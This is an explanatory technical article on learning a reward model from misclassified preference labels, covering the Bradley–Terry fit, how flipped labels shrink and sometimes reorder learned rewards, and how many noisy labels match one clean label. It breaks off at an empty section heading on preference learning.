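# Learning a reward from misclassified feedback: what label errors do and when more queries make up for them

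## How a reward is learned from labels that a classifier supplies

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, people can often tell a good summary from a poor one without being able to state a rule that a computer could apply. Engineers therefore collect judgements on examples of the system's behaviour, fit a function (the *reward model*) that predicts those judgements, and train the system (the *policy*) to score well on that function. When people supply the judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

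*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the procedure work with deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious formula. But human answers are slow and expensive, so much of the feedback now comes from machines. A language model compares two answers, a program tests a piece of code, or a decoder estimates a person's opinion from brain signals. Each of these is a binary classifier that makes mistakes.

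### From two answers to one label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The chatbot, which is the policy here, writes two answers. A recommends ten minutes and B recommends four. A person receives a *query*, which is a request to pick the better answer, and prefers A. The system picks up this preference as a signal, such as a mouse click, a spoken word or a pattern of brain activity. A *labelling classifier* then turns the signal into a binary label, "A" or "B". This step is trivial for a mouse click, but a classifier that decodes brain activity will sometimes record "B" for a person who meant "A".

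Often an AI judge, a language model instructed to compare answers, reads both answers and outputs the label with no person involved. A hurried annotator can also be treated as a labelling classifier with its own error rate.

The remaining steps are the same whatever produced the label. The label joins thousands of others in a dataset, an optimiser fits the reward model to them, and the policy trains against the resulting scores. Fitting uses only the answers and the labels. If the decoder recorded "B" for the egg question by mistake, no later step can reveal the error, and only the other labels can outweigh it.

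For language models, the last step usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the model the policy started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the policy as maximising the reward minus this penalty, weighted by β. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to them.

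### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. People also use the formula to rank chess players and chatbots. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to rank twelve language models from 2,038 user votes, each between two data analyses.

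Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

and training lowers its average over the dataset. Say the reward model currently gives the ten-minute egg a score of 2 and the four-minute egg a score of 1. The label "A" then costs 0.31 and the label "B" costs 1.31. The push that a label exerts on the gap equals one minus the probability that the model gave to that label, which is 0.27 for "A" and 0.73 for "B". A label that the model already expected moves it little. A surprising one moves it a lot, whether the surprise comes from a real preference or from a decoder's mistake.

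The gap between the two answers' scores stays finite because labels on similar pairs conflict. If 73% of those labels favour the first answer, the best-fitting gap is 1. The scores reflect how often each answer wins, so a classifier that changes those frequencies changes the reward.

Several results in later sections concern direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that needs no separate reward model. It uses the known solution to the penalised objective. For a given reward r, the best policy π gives each answer its probability under the starting model π_ref, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so this term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model's reward difference. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the same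 logistic loss, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. A flipped label enters the loss in the same place, but it affects the policy directly instead of through a reward model.

### Two kinds of label and the table of errors

A *pairwise* label, like the one in the egg example, marks A as better than B. A *pointwise* label marks a single answer as good or bad, or as correct or incorrect. Automatic tests naturally give pointwise labels, and the usual fit treats σ(r(A)) as the probability that A is labelled "good". People tend to be more consistent when they compare pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their rankings agreed better when they compared pairs. A strict annotator and a generous one can still agree on which picture is better. Some datasets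 also record how much better one answer is than the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to grades such as "slightly better" by learning thresholds along the reward gap.

A classifier that gives pointwise labels can go wrong in two ways:

| | Label "good" | Label "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is good** | true positive | false negative |
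| **Answer is bad** | false positive | true negative |

The true positive rate is the share of good answers that receive the label "good", and the false positive rate is the share of bad answers that receive it. A classifier with rates of 90% and 20% has an accuracy of 85% on 100 good and 100 bad answers. On 100 good and 900 bad answers, its accuracy is still 81%, but 180 of its 270 "good" labels are wrong. Accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad answers, even when the two rates are fixed. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.7, is called Youden's J.

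Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that judges with similar accuracy can make very different mixes of false positives and false negatives. Ten language models, given the correct answers, marked responses to 600 hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. How the researchers set up the judge barely affected accuracy, but switching the model changed the share of errors that were false positives by up to 56 percentage points. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 made about 1.3 false negatives for every false positive, measured against a majority of experts, while the stricter Claude and Gemini judges made more than three.

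The table is simpler for pairwise labels because the choice of which answer to call A is arbitrary. If the software shuffles the order of the answers, mistaking A for B and mistaking B for A become equally common, so a single error rate ε covers both and J is 1 − 2ε. Shuffling matters because some judges favour the answer in a particular position. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, swapped the order of the answers for a set of fast judging models that answer without written reasoning. The strongest models changed their verdict on 8% to 13% of pairs, and a small one did so on 39%.

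### Indecision, slips and misreadings

People use the word "noise" for at least three different events, and only some of them belong in ε.

Someone who finds two answers about equally good may pick A today and B tomorrow. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for this indecision, since a small gap in reward makes the choice close to fifty-fifty. Such a label is clean because it reflects a weak preference, and a reward model needs to learn that the preference is weak.

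A person can also slip, by clicking on B while clearly preferring A, or by misreading "four" as "fourteen". Slips do not become less likely as the gap between the options widens. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the error rate is 5%, and the predicted probability never rises above 95%, however wide the gap.

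In a misreading, the person sends the correct signal and the classifier gives it the wrong label. Below, ε always includes misreadings. It also includes slips when the person is the classifier, as a hurried annotator is. When a decoder reads the person's signal, its measured error rate usually omits the person's slips, so one has to combine the two rates. If slips occur on 5% of queries and misreadings occur independently on 10%, 14% of labels are flipped. This is slightly less than the sum because a misreading sometimes undoes a slip.

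Indecision can substantially inflate a figure for "noise". In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) count as noise every label that goes against the order of a reference reward model's scores, and they put the noise in common preference datasets at 20% to 40%. One of their simulated labellers has no fault except indecision. It follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with a parameter that sets how random its choices are. At roughly the neutral setting, its choices went against the scores on a little over 20% of pairs of summaries and nearly 30% of pairs of chatbot answers. The exact shares depend on the scale of the scores, but a dataset can evidently show "noise" of this size even when ε is zero.

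### Why disagreement is not an error rate

The error rate ε of human annotators can be well below the rate at which they disagree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. If every disagreement comes from an error, and each expert errs independently with the same probability ε, then two experts disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). Setting that to 28.6% gives an ε of about 17%. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels, which is too pessimistic because, under the same assumption, a model that was always right would match a single expert 83% of the time.

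Most disagreement between annotators does not seem to be error. In two datasets where several people judged each pair, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found opposed preferences on 39% and 24% of pairs. Over three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Ties account for some of the rest. When five annotators judged 120 pairs for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of their disagreements were between a "tie" and a definite choice.

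People also disagree with themselves. In a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of them overall, but in only 59% (17 of 29) of those where the original preference had been slight.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one vote per person cannot distinguish between three explanations for an even split, because all three produce the same data. Everyone may be wavering, half the people may firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or everyone may think the answers equal and guess because the form has no button for a tie. Asking the same people again reveals the firm split, since people with firm preferences repeat their votes and waverers contradict themselves half the time. Adding a tie button reveals the forced guesses.

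High agreement does not prove accuracy either. In *TaP* (2025), language models working as annotators agreed with one another on more than 90% of 300 samples, compared with nearly 80% for humans. The models may be more accurate, or they may share habits that lead them to the same errors, which an agreement rate cannot reveal.

### How accurate current labellers are

An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what it was measured against. A common benchmark for reward models is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). On most of its questions, the model has to score one acceptable answer above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. For factual grading, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared an AI judge with three graduate annotators.

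| Labeller | Yardstick | Match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten language models, average | Correctness of an exam answer, solution supplied | 96.5% | Vaugrante and Hagendorff |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Which of two answers is correct (JudgeBench) | 94.7% | Subramanian |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Same | 84.4% | Subramanian |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Same | 70.1% | Subramanian |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Human grading of factual answers | 90–93% | *Blind Men and the Elephant* |
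| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Best of four answers (sample of RewardBench 2) | 88.5% | Subramanian |
| Best reward model, mid-2025 | RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | Malik and colleagues |
| AI judges of several kinds | Human votes on chatbot answers, ties removed | 80–86% | Subramanian |
| Three AI judges | Single users' votes on data analyses | 66–67% | Sun and colleagues |
| Human annotators | Another annotator | nearly 80% | *TaP* |
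| Human experts | Another expert, on research reports | 71.4% | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* |

The top figure is somewhat inflated, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff determined most of the correct verdicts by a near-unanimous vote of the same judges they were testing. Human agreement on older datasets is similar to or lower than on the newer ones. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, and Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite about 63% for a widely used dataset from Anthropic.

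AI judges are most accurate when an answer can be checked and least accurate when they are compared with individual people's votes. Part of that drop comes from a difference in aims. Sun and colleagues identified 37 comparisons in which, by the AI judges' own assessment, one report had the better charts and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, and the users chose it in 40%. When a judge chose the more correct report and the user chose the other, the judge was wrong if the reward is meant to capture what users like, but the user was wrong if it is meant to capture sound statistics. So ε is undefined until someone decides whose preferences the labels should represent.

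Another part of the drop comes from indecision in the votes, which no improvement to the judge would remove. When the Bradley–Terry gap between two answers is 1, a judge that always picks the better answer still matches only 73% of single votes.

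## What flipped labels do to the learned reward

Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about the egg, and 90 prefer A, the ten-minute answer. A decoder reads their choices from brain signals and gets 20% of them wrong, whichever answer the person prefers. On average it records "A" for 72 of the 90 people who prefer A and for 2 of the 10 who prefer B. The dataset then contains 74 labels for A instead of 90.

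In general, if a clean label favours A with probability p and the classifier flips every label with the same probability ε, the observed probability is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use this formula for classification in general, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply it to preferences between a language model's answers. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

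q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipped labels multiply every probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 for the decoder. While ε is below one half, no probability crosses one half. When ε is exactly one half, each label is equally likely to favour either option, and when ε is higher, the majority of labels on every pair favours the wrong one.

Engineers cannot tell from the labels alone whether the flip rate ε is above or below one half, because a reward with flip rate ε produces the same data as the opposite reward with flip rate 1 − ε. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates flip rates from preference labels and, for this reason, treats the rate as identifiable only below one half. Engineers therefore need a reason beyond the labels to believe that their classifier does better than chance.

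Pointwise labels can have different error rates for good and bad answers. If an answer deserves the label "good" with probability p, it receives that label with probability equal to the false positive rate plus J times p, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, an answer that deserves "good" 45% of the time receives it 51.5% of the time. Label errors can therefore move a probability across one half, but they preserve the order of the answers as long as J is positive.

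### How the reward gaps shrink

A Bradley–Terry fit turns the share of labels for A into a reward gap, ln(q/(1 − q)). Clean labels for the egg question would give ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. The decoder's labels give ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half as much. When only 60% of people prefer A, the observed probability is 56% and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A clean gap g becomes

ln[((1 − ε)e^g + ε) / (εe^g + 1 − ε)].

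| Error rate ε | Gap when 60% prefer A | Gap when 90% prefer A | Gap when 99% prefer A | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | none |
| 5% | 0.36 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε times their true size. Large gaps shrink proportionally more because the observed probability can't exceed 1 − ε, which limits the gap a pair's labels can support to ln((1 − ε)/ε). At a 20% error rate, the lead of an answer that 99% of people prefer is only 0.30 larger than that of an answer that 90% prefer, compared with 2.40 larger with clean labels. Even the 5% error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed shrinks the largest gap in the table by 40%.

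This happens because, in the Bradley–Terry model, the only reason for picking the worse answer is that the two answers have similar rewards. In a fit that doesn't account for the decoder's mistakes, those mistakes therefore look like weak preferences.

The same bias occurs in logistic regression, of which the Bradley–Terry fit is a special case. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) cites J. B. Copas's 1988 model, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularization* (2021) proves that with one explanatory variable, and under mild conditions, mislabelled data always make ordinary logistic regression underestimate the coefficient. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in large neural reward models, whose predicted probabilities gathered around one half as the share of flipped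 labels rose.

### Distortion and scatter

The shrinkage is a *distortion*, meaning it remains no matter how many labels one collects. Flips also add *scatter*, the random variation between one finite dataset and the next, which more labels do reduce.

Take a pair on which 60% of people prefer A. With 101 clean labels, the majority favours B by chance about 2% of the time. If the classifier flips 20% of labels, that risk rises to about 11%, because the expected lead in the labels shrinks to 56 to 44. With 1,001 labels at the same flip rate, the risk is below one in 10,000. More labels therefore reduce the random error, but they don't correct the fitted reward gap, which converges to 0.24 instead of the clean value of 0.41. Correcting it takes a better classifier or a loss that allows for the flips.

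Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trains policies directly on comparisons between attempts at a task, without a reward model. Yu proves that flipping each label independently with probability ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε and does not reduce the variance of each label. An error rate of 20% therefore shrinks the expected update to 60% of what it would be with correct labels.

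Theories of reward learning often leave out the distortion from flipped labels. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, divide a reward model's error into a stochastic part, from having finitely many comparisons, and an approximation part, from the network's limited capacity. Even if both parts were zero, the learned reward would still be wrong, because a perfect network with unlimited data would exactly reproduce the preference frequencies as distorted by the flips.

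### Which uses of the reward survive

Some uses of a reward need only the order of two answers. If an engineer samples several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, halving every gap between scores doesn't change which answer is kept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) takes the main requirement to be that the learned reward ranks answers as the true reward does, and treats accurate probabilities as less important. Flipped labels don't move any pair's probability across one half, so a model that can fit every pair separately meets this requirement, given enough labels.

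Other uses depend on the size of the gaps. Under the drift penalty, the best policy weights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). If the two egg answers start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the policy recommends ten minutes 98.8% of the time with the clean gap of 2.20, but only 89% of the time with the shrunken gap of 1.05. DPO has the same problem.

Lowering β would give the weakened reward more influence on the policy, but no single value restores the clean policy for every pair. The β needed is 0.24 for the egg question, 0.30 for a pair on which 60% of people agree and 0.15 for one on which 99% do. The shrinkage can also change which answer scores higher when engineers add a second term to the reward. For example, a length penalty that subtracts 1.5 points from answer A would leave it ahead by 0.70 under the clean reward but behind by 0.45 under the shrunken one.

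Summing rewards across prompts is the use most vulnerable to flipped labels, because a sum weighs large gaps against small ones. Suppose a change to the policy removes a dangerous mistake on one prompt, where 99% of people prefer the new answer, and makes the wording slightly worse on eight others, where 60% prefer the old answer. Under the clean reward, the change gains 4.60 on the first prompt and loses 0.405 on each of the other eight, or 3.24 in total, so it is an improvement. With 20% of the labels flipped, the gain is 1.35 and the losses total 1.93. The old policy now has the higher total learned reward, although the learned reward still ranks the two answers correctly on all nine prompts.

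A policy that could adjust its answer to each prompt independently would avoid this by keeping the gain without the losses. Real policies share their parameters across prompts, so improving one answer can worsen another. Tasks with many steps inherently involve this trade-off, because an action that increases reward now may reduce it later. Yu notes that an increasing transformation of the per-step reward need not preserve the ranking of total rewards.

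Normalising the rewards does not solve the problem either. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to a prompt and rescales their rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Yu notes that this cancels only changes that multiply all the rewards in a group by the same constant or add the same constant to them. Flipped labels instead shrink large gaps between rewards more than small ones.

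### Why a restricted model can get the order wrong

A model that can give every pair its own gap orders the answers in each pair correctly, because it matches the observed frequency on that pair, which lies on the correct side of one half. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove this for unrestricted models and a wide class of losses that includes the logistic loss. A linear model has fewer degrees of freedom because it multiplies each feature of an answer by a fixed weight, so a change that improves the fit on one pair can worsen it on another.

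Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, study a tiny example by the computer scientists Philip Long and Rocco Servedio in which this goes badly wrong. Translated into rewards, it has two features, which one might call correctness and detail, and four pairs in which A is always the better answer:

| Pair | A's lead in correctness | A's lead in detail | Fitted gap after 20% flips |
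|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

With clean labels, a linear reward can order all four pairs correctly using correctness alone, and the optimiser can keep raising that weight until every gap is wide. With flips, a fifth of the labels on pair 1 favour B, so a very wide gap there increases the loss. The weight on correctness stops at 1.64 and adds only 0.08 to the gap in each of the other pairs. The loss is then reduced most by a weight of 2.60 on detail, which brings the prediction for pair 4 closer to the observed 80% but makes the gaps for pairs 2 and 3 negative. The model now orders half the pairs wrongly, and would do so even with unlimited data.

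Long and Servedio's result covers any error rate above zero and a broad family of convex losses, and many later researchers blamed the losses for the failure. Mansour and colleagues show that decision trees and nearest-neighbour models learn the right answer from the same data with the same losses, so the fault lies with the linear model. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out, however, that a more flexible model needs a larger sample, which amounts to accepting more variance in exchange for less bias.

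The example is a worst case, and linear models often do much better. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that when flips are independent of the features, and the features vary equally in all directions, flips shorten the vector of fitted weights without changing its direction. The learned reward then ranks options in the same order, but with smaller differences between them.

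Their simulations with random flips, at rates from 10% to 40%, are consistent with this. The ordinary loss and a loss corrected for the flip rate both missed the true direction by an average of 0.383 radians (about 22 degrees), compared with about 9 degrees when the true labels were restored. The correction reduced the overall error in the weights from 63% to 41% of the true weight vector's length. Since the corrected loss is unbiased, most of the added error in direction is probably random variation.

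### One score per answer is also a restriction

Even a large neural network usually gives each answer a single score, so the gaps between answers have to add up, but flipped labels can imply gaps that don't. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, clean labels imply gaps of 2.20 between A and B, 2.20 between B and C, and 4.39 between A and C. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the first two gaps shrink to 1.05 each, which add up to 2.09 before rounding, while the labels imply a gap of only 1.34 between A and C.

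No set of scores satisfies all three, so training can only approximate them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training produces the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted gaps are 0.82, 0.82 and 1.64. The last gap can exceed the limit of 1.39 because that limit applies to what a pair's own labels support, and here other comparisons also help determine the scores.

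This compromise preserves the order of the answers when the dataset compares all pairs equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data then ranks answers by their average probability of winning (the Borda count). Flips change an average of b to ε + (1 − 2ε)b, so the ranking stays the same.

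Uneven comparisons can put the learned rewards in the wrong order. Suppose four answers, A to D, have true rewards of 5.0, 4.4, 2.2 and 0, and people compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. At an error rate of 20%, the learned reward for A is only 1.36 above D's, while the learned gaps from B to C and from C to D add up to 2.09. B therefore ranks above A, even though the better answer in each compared pair wins most of the labels. A dataset with one pair of answers per prompt contains no such chains, but they can arise when people rank many answers, or many chatbots, by comparing only some of the pairs.

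### Flips compared with a higher temperature

Indecision can also weaken the labels. To describe a labeller who is more or less decisive than usual, researchers add a *temperature* T to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B))/T).

Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so people who agreed 90% of the time agree 75% of the time. A 20% flip rate gives a similar figure, 74%, but the two kinds of noise differ more on easier pairs. In the next table, the temperature is 1.67, which multiplies small gaps by 0.6, as the flips do.

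| Clean probability | Clean gap | After 20% flips: probability | After 20% flips: gap | At T = 1.67: probability | At T = 1.67: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 79% | 1.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 | 94% | 2.76 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 80% | 1.38 | 98% | 4.14 |

Flips distort the learned reward in a way that no rescaling can remove, whereas a higher temperature only divides the whole reward by one number, T. After that division, reward gaps still add up and sums of rewards keep their order. GRPO's rescaling cancels the change, and dividing β by T restores the clean policy. With enough labels, a fit that ignores the temperature gets only the scale wrong.

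Neither a labeller's overall accuracy nor its answers on close calls reveal which kind of noise it has. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu observe that a flip on a close call cannot be told apart from ordinary indecision, and that such flips bias any estimate of the reward's scale. Easy queries distinguish the two better. On a pair that 99.9% of people would judge the same way, the indecisive labeller in the table is right 98% of the time and the flipping classifier is right 80% of the time. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* handles the ambiguity by estimating the scale and a provisional flip rate together, on comparisons that were not used to fit the reward.

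## How many noisy labels equal one clean label

Collecting more labels reduces the scatter that flipped labels cause. The *equivalence ratio* is the number of noisy labels that carry as much information as one clean label. In the simplest case it equals 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, so a classifier that is right 80% of the time needs about 2.8 labels to replace each clean one.

### Signal and scatter in an average of labels

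In a close pair of answers, 55% of people might prefer A and 45% might prefer B. If each label for A counts as +1 and each label for B as −1, the expected average of clean labels is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. This average is the signal, because its sign shows which answer most people prefer. If the classifier flips 20% of the labels, the expected share for A falls to 53% and the signal falls to 0.06. In general, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ε.

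Flipping some of the labels hardly changes their standard deviation, which is almost exactly 1 for any label that is +1 or −1 about equally often. The average of n independent labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 400 clean labels this is 0.05, so the signal of 0.1 is two standard deviations above zero, and the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. For a signal of 0.06 to be two standard deviations above zero, the standard deviation of the average has to fall to 0.03, which takes 1,111 labels, or 2.78 times as many.

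The same steps work for any error rate. A signal that is 1 − 2ε times as large needs scatter that is 1 − 2ε times as large. Scatter falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so N noisy labels match n clean ones when

N/n = 1/(1 − 2ε)².

Yu's result on training updates leads to the same ratio, because there too flips shrink the signal but not the variance.

| Accuracy | 1 − 2ε | Noisy labels per clean label | Information per noisy label, relative to a clean one |
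|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.23 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.56 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 2.78 | 36% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 6.25 | 16% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 | 4% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 | 1% |

The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label rises steeply as accuracy falls toward 50%. Improving a classifier from 55% to 60% accuracy cuts the number of labels needed by three quarters, while improving one from 90% to 95% cuts it by about a fifth. If the errors that Subramanian's judges made on JudgeBench were random flips, one label from Claude Opus 5.5 (94.7% accurate) would be worth about five from Claude Haiku 5.5 (70.1%).

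When two independent sources of error occur in sequence, their ratios multiply. A person who answers 5% of queries wrongly has a ratio of 1.23, and a decoder that misreads 10% of signals has a ratio of 1.56, so together they require 1.93 labels for each clean one. For pointwise labels, Youden's J replaces 1 − 2ε. With the rates of 90% and 20% used earlier, J is 0.7, so about two noisy labels equal one clean label when answers deserve "good" about half the time.

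### Angluin and Laird's argument

The factor 1 − 2ε appeared in learning theory long before anyone trained reward models. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) asked how many examples a learner needs to find a nearly correct yes-or-no rule when some of the labels are wrong. In their example, a trainee customs official has to learn to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, officials search every traveller, and the trainee looks for a rule that fits the results. A search sometimes misses contraband or finds some that someone else put in the luggage, and each result is wrong with the same probability, whoever the traveller is.

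Suppose the trainee has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. With clean results, a single disagreement is enough to discard a rule. With noisy results, even the right rule disagrees with some labels, so Angluin and Laird choose the rule that disagrees least often. Let w be the share of travellers whom a rule judges wrongly. The rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label correct, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. This happens at a rate of

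w(1 − ε) + (1 − w)ε = ε + w(1 − 2ε).

The right rule disagrees with the labels at the error rate, ε. A rule that misjudges at least a share τ of the travellers disagrees at a rate at least τ(1 − 2ε) higher. (Angluin and Laird write η for the error rate, so their factor is 1 − 2η.) If τ is 20% and the error rate is 10%, the right rule disagrees with 10% of the labels and the bad rule with at least 26%. At an error rate of 40%, the figures are 40% and at least 44%.

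It remains to collect enough labels to detect the margin. The right rule is sure to beat every bad one if each rule's observed rate of disagreement lies within half a margin of its expected rate. The chance that a given rule misses by more than that falls exponentially with the number of labels times the square of the margin. Adding up this chance over all N rules shows that

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2ε)²)

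labels are enough for the trainee to end up with a rule that misjudges at most a share τ of travellers, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the customs official, Angluin and Laird suggest a τ of 20% and a δ of 2%. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula then gives 900 labels at an error rate of 10%, 1,600 at 20% and 14,400 at 40%. These numbers stand in the same proportion as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Because N appears only inside a logarithm, doubling the list of rules adds only 6% to each of them.

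The learner doesn't need to be given ε. It can estimate ε as the lowest rate at which any rule on the list disagrees with the labels, because the right rule disagrees with them at rate ε. But this works only if one rule on the list is perfect and clean labels never contradict each other. Preference labels contradict each other whenever people are undecided, and the estimate would then include this indecision as well as label errors.

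### Sharper bounds and their limits

The 1988 formula is too pessimistic because it divides by τ² rather than τ. It gives 576 labels when ε is zero, but a trainee who knew that the labels were clean could discard a rule after one disagreement, a method that divides by τ and needs only 55. Philip Laird had already calculated a better bound in 1987, which also divides by τ and has the same factor (1 − 2ε)² as the 1988 formula. A comparison between two rules depends only on the travellers they judge differently, because a wrong label on anyone else counts equally against both.

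Could a cleverer learner avoid the factor (1 − 2ε)²? Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, show that it could not. Their argument counts bits. A learner that reliably finds a nearly correct rule must have gained a certain number of bits about which rule is right, and all of them come from the labels. When the error rate is not close to zero, they show that each label supplies at most a number of bits proportional to τ(1 − 2ε)². For many natural families of rules, every learner therefore needs on the order of

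V log(1/τ) / (τ(1 − 2ε)²)

labels, where V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family is. Laird's analysis yields an upper bound of the same order, so neither bound leaves room for much improvement.

This result also implies that, when clean labels never contradict each other, the equivalence ratio rises slowly with the required accuracy. As that accuracy increases, the number of clean labels needed grows in proportion to 1/τ, while the number of noisy labels needed grows faster, by an extra factor of log(1/τ).

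*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) gives a limit that applies to every label. When two candidate rewards predict different label frequencies on a pair, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions measures how much a label helps to tell the rewards apart. Flipping labels at rate ε leaves at most (1 − 2ε)² of this divergence. Since the divergences of independent labels add, matching the total from n clean labels takes at least n/(1 − 2ε)² noisy ones. The ratios in the table are therefore minimums, and departures from the simplest case can only raise them.

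van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, prove a more general result, which covers missing and ambiguous labels as well as flipped ones. If the learner's error falls in proportion to 1/√n with clean labels, it still does so with corrupted ones, and only the constant in front changes. Their general lower bound guarantees an increase of just 1/(1 − 2ε) in the number of labels, which is 1.67 at a 20% error rate instead of 2.78. It is weaker because it measures the difference between two predictions by total variation, which flips multiply by 1 − 2ε instead of by its square.

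All of these bounds concern how much information the labels contain, but a learner also needs to find the rule in a reasonable time. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for rules that join conditions with "and", so no fast general method is likely to exist. Efficient methods may therefore need more labels. Wang, Zarifis and their co-authors studied linear rules for which every example lies at least a distance γ from the dividing line. Roughly 1/(γ²τ) labels contain enough information, but their efficient algorithm uses about 1/(γ²τ²), and they present evidence that the gap is inherent. For a learner that may misjudge 1% of cases (τ = 0.01), the second number is 100 times the first.

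### The same factor in preference learning

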